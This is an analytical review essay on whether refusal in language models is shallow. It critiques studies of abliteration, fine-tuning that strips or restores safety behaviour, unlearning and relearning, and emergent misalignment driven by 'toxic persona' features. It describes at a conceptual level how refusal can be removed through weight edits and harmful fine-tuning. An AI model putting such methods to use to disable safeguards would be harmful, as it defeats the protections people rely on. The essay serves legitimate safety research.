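If refusal is easy to remove because safety training comes late and teaches little besides refusing, then teaching safety during pretraining might make it harder to remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, using versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of data. One version was trained on unfiltered text, and another was trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Further versions added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material, along with tags marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or both.

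Agnihotri and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to every version and gave each one 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The version with safe text and rewritten passages had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before the edit, but complied with many of them afterwards. Adding either tags or refusals reduced this drop in refusals. The version with all the ingredients had the smallest drop and still refused most harmful requests. A broader mixture of safety data apparently made refusal harder to remove, but a higher initial refusal rate did not.

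Their explanation is that the broader mixture spreads signs of harm over more features, so no single direction carries them all. They did not measure this spread. They also conclude that training only on refusals is easy to neutralise, but none of the versions they list was trained that way. The version with refusals and no tags was also trained on rewritten passages, and it held up fairly well.

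The edit is another reason for caution. The study describes subtracting each group's own average from its activations before looking for the direction of greatest variation. That step removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is what the usual refusal direction captures. The resulting direction may still affect refusal, but a version that kept refusing may have done so only because the edit used a direction poorly suited to that version. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate near 50% is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and the study reports no error bars.

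Agnihotri and colleagues measured the share of refusals removed but not the damage to general abilities. To show that a recipe makes removing refusal more damaging, an experimenter would have to search for the best edit against each version and compare the damage when the edits remove the same share of refusals.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that the difficulty of removing refusal from released models varied with the pair of models, the method and the budget.

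## Recovery after removal

Further training can show whether an edit erased a behaviour or only disconnected it. If the behaviour returns after light training, or after training on something else, then something left in the model restored it, and it isn't shallow in the full sense. (Unlike self-repair, this kind of recovery changes the weights.)

Suppose someone ablates refusal in a model, then trains the model on recipes, and it starts to refuse harmful requests again. The recipes contain no refusals, so the behaviour must have come from whatever the edit left behind. If the training data had included twenty refusals, the model might have recovered its old disposition or learned a new one. To tell which happened, we need to know how many examples a model needs to learn to refuse for the first time.

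### Measuring the savings

Memory researchers use the term "savings" for the effort that people are spared when they relearn something they have forgotten. The same idea gives a measure of recoverability:

S = 1 − (examples needed to restore) / (examples needed to train from scratch)

If 20 examples restore refusal in an edited model and training refusal from scratch takes 400, S = 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. A value of 0 means that the edited model needs as many examples as training from scratch, and a negative value means that the edit made the behaviour harder to learn.

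The result depends heavily on how the 400 was obtained. A developer may have chosen to use 10,000 refusals in safety training, but the model may have needed far fewer. The right control is a base model that never had the disposition, trained identically on the same examples until it refuses equally often. If the base model needs only 25 examples, S is 0.2, whereas the developer's figure would have given 0.998. Most of the speed of recovery would then come from pretraining, which included a great deal of text about harm and many polite refusals.

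A base model also has to learn to answer like an assistant, which could inflate the number of examples it needs. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because its developers have already trained it to answer like an assistant, but not to refuse.

Even with proper controls, S measures only how much the processing that survived the edit speeds up relearning. A model that refused by matching requests against a list of alarming words could also relearn refusal quickly if the list survived, so a high S doesn't show that the surviving processing is sophisticated.

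### Facts and concepts that come back

Research on unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a model, has the same problem with baselines. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that the number of relearning steps alone can't show whether the information was hidden or removed. To avoid this problem, they retrain the model on some facts and test it on others.

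"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" describes an experiment in which Llama 3 8B was made to unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The model was then retrained on four fifths of the facts and tested on the rest. Knowing the year of one event does little to help guess the year of another, so an improvement on the remaining facts is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, when the methods preserved the model's other knowledge.

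Deeb and Roger also ran a control with invented people and random birthdays. They trained a model that had never seen these birthdays on some of them, then tested it on the others with four-option multiple-choice questions. It got at most 31.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so training on some of the birthdays taught the model almost nothing about the rest.

When the model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and was then made to unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods held up much better against retraining, which recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. If the original accuracy was 90%, guessing alone, at 25% accuracy, would count as a 28% recovery, so these methods may have removed nearly everything. Like these birthdays, refusal is learned after pretraining, so it might be easier to erase than a fact learned in pretraining. But this result comes from one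 artificial dataset, and a birthday is very different from a disposition.

The design is also hard to apply to refusal. A model that learns to decline requests about bombs will probably also decline some requests about fraud, even if it has never refused before. Testing a retrained model on topics that the retraining left out would therefore still require a comparison with a model that had never refused.

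A fast recovery can look more impressive than it is, as in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then set to zero the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score had risen to 0.915, and an earlier layer now had the largest share of the neurons that represented place names.

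The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so retraining for two reduces the number by one third. The true reduction could be larger, since the retrained model was first scored after its second pass and may have recovered earlier, or smaller, since the original model may have reached 0.915 before its third. A fair control would, like the retrained model, be missing half its neurons.

In another small model, DistilGPT2, the targeted pruning lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The targeted pruning hardly harmed this model, so we can learn little about it from its quick recovery.

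### Does refusal return after its direction is removed?

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, and they know of no earlier study of the question. They built the refusal edit into the weights of five chat models, then trained copies of each model further in one of two ordinary ways. Some copies received 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and others received about 420 steps of reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model scoring the answers. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

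| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Refusal can return after an edit has almost eliminated it. Fine-tuning on data that was not chosen to counteract the edit raised the average refusal rate from 0.06 to 0.61.

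However, the data contained some refusals. Glass and colleagues estimate that they make up about one in a thousand OpenOrca answers. If each step used 32 examples, the models would have seen about 33 refusals. That seems very few, but the experiment didn't include a model that had never refused, so it doesn't give a value for S. That comparison matters because the same fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 0.60 to 0.79, so the data could teach a model to refuse more than it had before. Repeating the experiment with every refusal filtered out would show whether refusal can return after training on data unrelated to it.

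The strength of the edit may also have affected recovery. The experimenters removed the direction completely from the Llama models but only weakened it in Qwen and SOLAR, which recovered the most. This may be because the weaker edit left more of the direction in place, though the models also differ in other ways.

Refusal barely returned under reinforcement learning, even though the reward model gave harmful answers low scores. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, and the edited models rarely refused. The two kinds of training also used different datasets and settings, so Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in recovery to the training method. Still, this result favours the view that refusal is shallow, because the removal lasted through hundreds of steps of training that somewhat encouraged refusal.

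The fine-tuned models did not regain refusal by undoing the edit. To check this, the researchers compared the original edit E, written as a change in the weights, with the later change U from training:

share reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two changes. Suppose a model has two weights, the edit is E = (−2, 0), and training then adds U = (0.01, 3). The share reversed is 0.02/4, or 0.5%. Training changed the weights more than the edit did, but almost none of that change reversed the edit. In the real models, further training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit.

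The models that began refusing again must therefore have done so through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues did not identify it or test whether the old direction still had any control over refusal. Computing a new difference-in-means direction from a recovered model and ablating it would show whether a single direction controlled refusal again. If it did, two different linear directions would have controlled refusal in turn, and removing the first would not have been enough to remove the disposition to refuse.

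### Restoring refusal with ten examples, or one

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusal even when no one edits the refusal direction, and training on a small number of safety examples can restore it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until neither model answered any of a set of harmful requests unsafely. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the models answered about 60 to 86% of the requests unsafely. Training on ten safety examples brought this back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough to do the same.

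These numbers are not enough to calculate S. One version of each model had received 256 extra safety examples, which would give 1 − 10/256, or 0.96, and the other had received about 10,000, which would give 0.999. The two values differ only because the experimenters chose datasets of different sizes. Both versions also started as released chat models that already gave unsafe answers to only 6 or 7% of the requests, so neither 256 nor 10,000 is the number of examples needed to learn to refuse from scratch.

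Some of the refusals came back without further training. When Guo and colleagues made Llama begin its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000. Apologies usually lead into refusals in ordinary text too, so pretraining may explain part of the effect, but it doesn't easily explain why the same phrase worked so much better in the second version. That version had apparently retained more of its safety training, even though harmless fine-tuning had made it unsafe as well.

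They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the switch to compliance. This inference is weak because a model computes its next-word scores directly from the last layer's activation, so copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred. They also observed that the score for refusal words still rises through the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned model, which is better evidence that something survived fine-tuning.

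Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the number of safety examples to one. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal to a question about bypassing security checks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
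|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models don't seem to have reached low scores by learning to refuse everything, because those that had also learned a useful task, such as summarising conversations, performed it about as well after the repair as before. In the table, each model ended slightly below its original rate, and Mistral, the least safe to begin with, was still the least safe afterwards. These results look more like the return of each model's earlier disposition than the effect of a new rule taught by the example. If the rule were new, there would be no particular reason for the results to follow the original rates so closely, though Mistral may just be slower to learn refusals.

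The repair used more information than a single example contains, because an algorithm picked the example from 256 candidates, partly by how closely the repaired model would match the original model's predictions on harmful requests. A fair comparison would be to train a helpful-only model on the same example for the same ten passes. If that model also began to refuse most harmful requests, the speed of the repair would be much stronger evidence about pretraining than about safety training.

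Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the safety gradient, the change in the weights that training on a safety example would make. It has low rank, and its main directions are nearly opposite to those of the harmful updates. This helps to explain why a small correction works, but it doesn't show that the restored behaviour is simple, just as the small updates for reasoning didn't show that reasoning is simple. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers different evidence that safety mechanisms survive fine-tuning. It measures how Llama-3 8B's loss varies around its current weights, and reports that fine-tuning on a task changed this pattern by 20.37% for general text but only 1.46% for harmful content. The smaller change for harmful content is not very surprising, though, since the model wasn't trained on harmful content.

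### The pull back to pretraining

There is also a theory that predicts the opposite kind of return, from refusal back to compliance. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. They then derive how much the fit to each dataset suffers when a small amount of new data disturbs the model. Roughly,

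(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to it) = the same constant for every dataset

The analogy is with springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. In experiments on several models, Ji and colleagues found that performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first and then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, training a model to abandon its alignment gave a lower loss than training it to adopt the alignment in the first place.

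This theory supports the argument that refusal is easy to undo because models learn it late and from little data, and it does so without relying on directions. However, the mathematics is idealised. It treats the model as having learned from all the datasets together, whereas developers put safety training near the end, where it can have more influence than the amount of data suggests. The theory also can't mean that every disturbance favours compliance, because the modest OpenOrca fine-tuning moved the edited models a long way towards refusing.

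### Quick changes in both directions

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have trained a disposition into a model and then trained it back out. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer.

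Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps. This is close to recovery under unrelated training, because the advice had nothing to do with code and did not discuss how an AI should behave. The advice suppressed the general malice but did not reverse all the effects of training on insecure code. The model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

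Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned many characters in pretraining, and that the bad code made it act as one of the unpleasant ones. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

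If this account is right, the quick recovery is weak evidence of how thoroughly developers aligned GPT-4o. A helpful-only version showed no general malice before the bad fine-tuning and became about as malicious as the standard version after it. Much of the decent character's content, like the toxic one's, may come from pretraining. Again, the missing comparison is with a model that never had the decent disposition and was trained on the same few examples of good behaviour.

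A removed behaviour doesn't always return. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) completely blocked the relevant part of activation space during training, and the misalignment did not reappear in a second pass through the data. It contrasts this with earlier work in which a penalty on misaligned features stopped working by the second pass. Two passes are a short test, but they show that a geometric intervention can remain effective through some of the training that opposes it.

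The results on refusal make it hard to judge depth by speed alone. If losing refusal after 100 harmless examples shows that refusal is shallow, then losing compliance after ten safety examples, or one, should show that compliance is shallow too. Both conclusions can be true if they concern only whether the model currently refuses or complies, which a little training can change in either direction. The capacity to refuse is separate from this current setting, and includes recognising harm, which often survives when refusals stop, and knowing how to decline. The capacity to comply includes the knowledge needed to answer. Each capacity seems to persist while the model is in the other setting, which would explain why switching takes so little training. But these experiments didn't try to destroy either capacity, so they can't establish how deep the capacities are.
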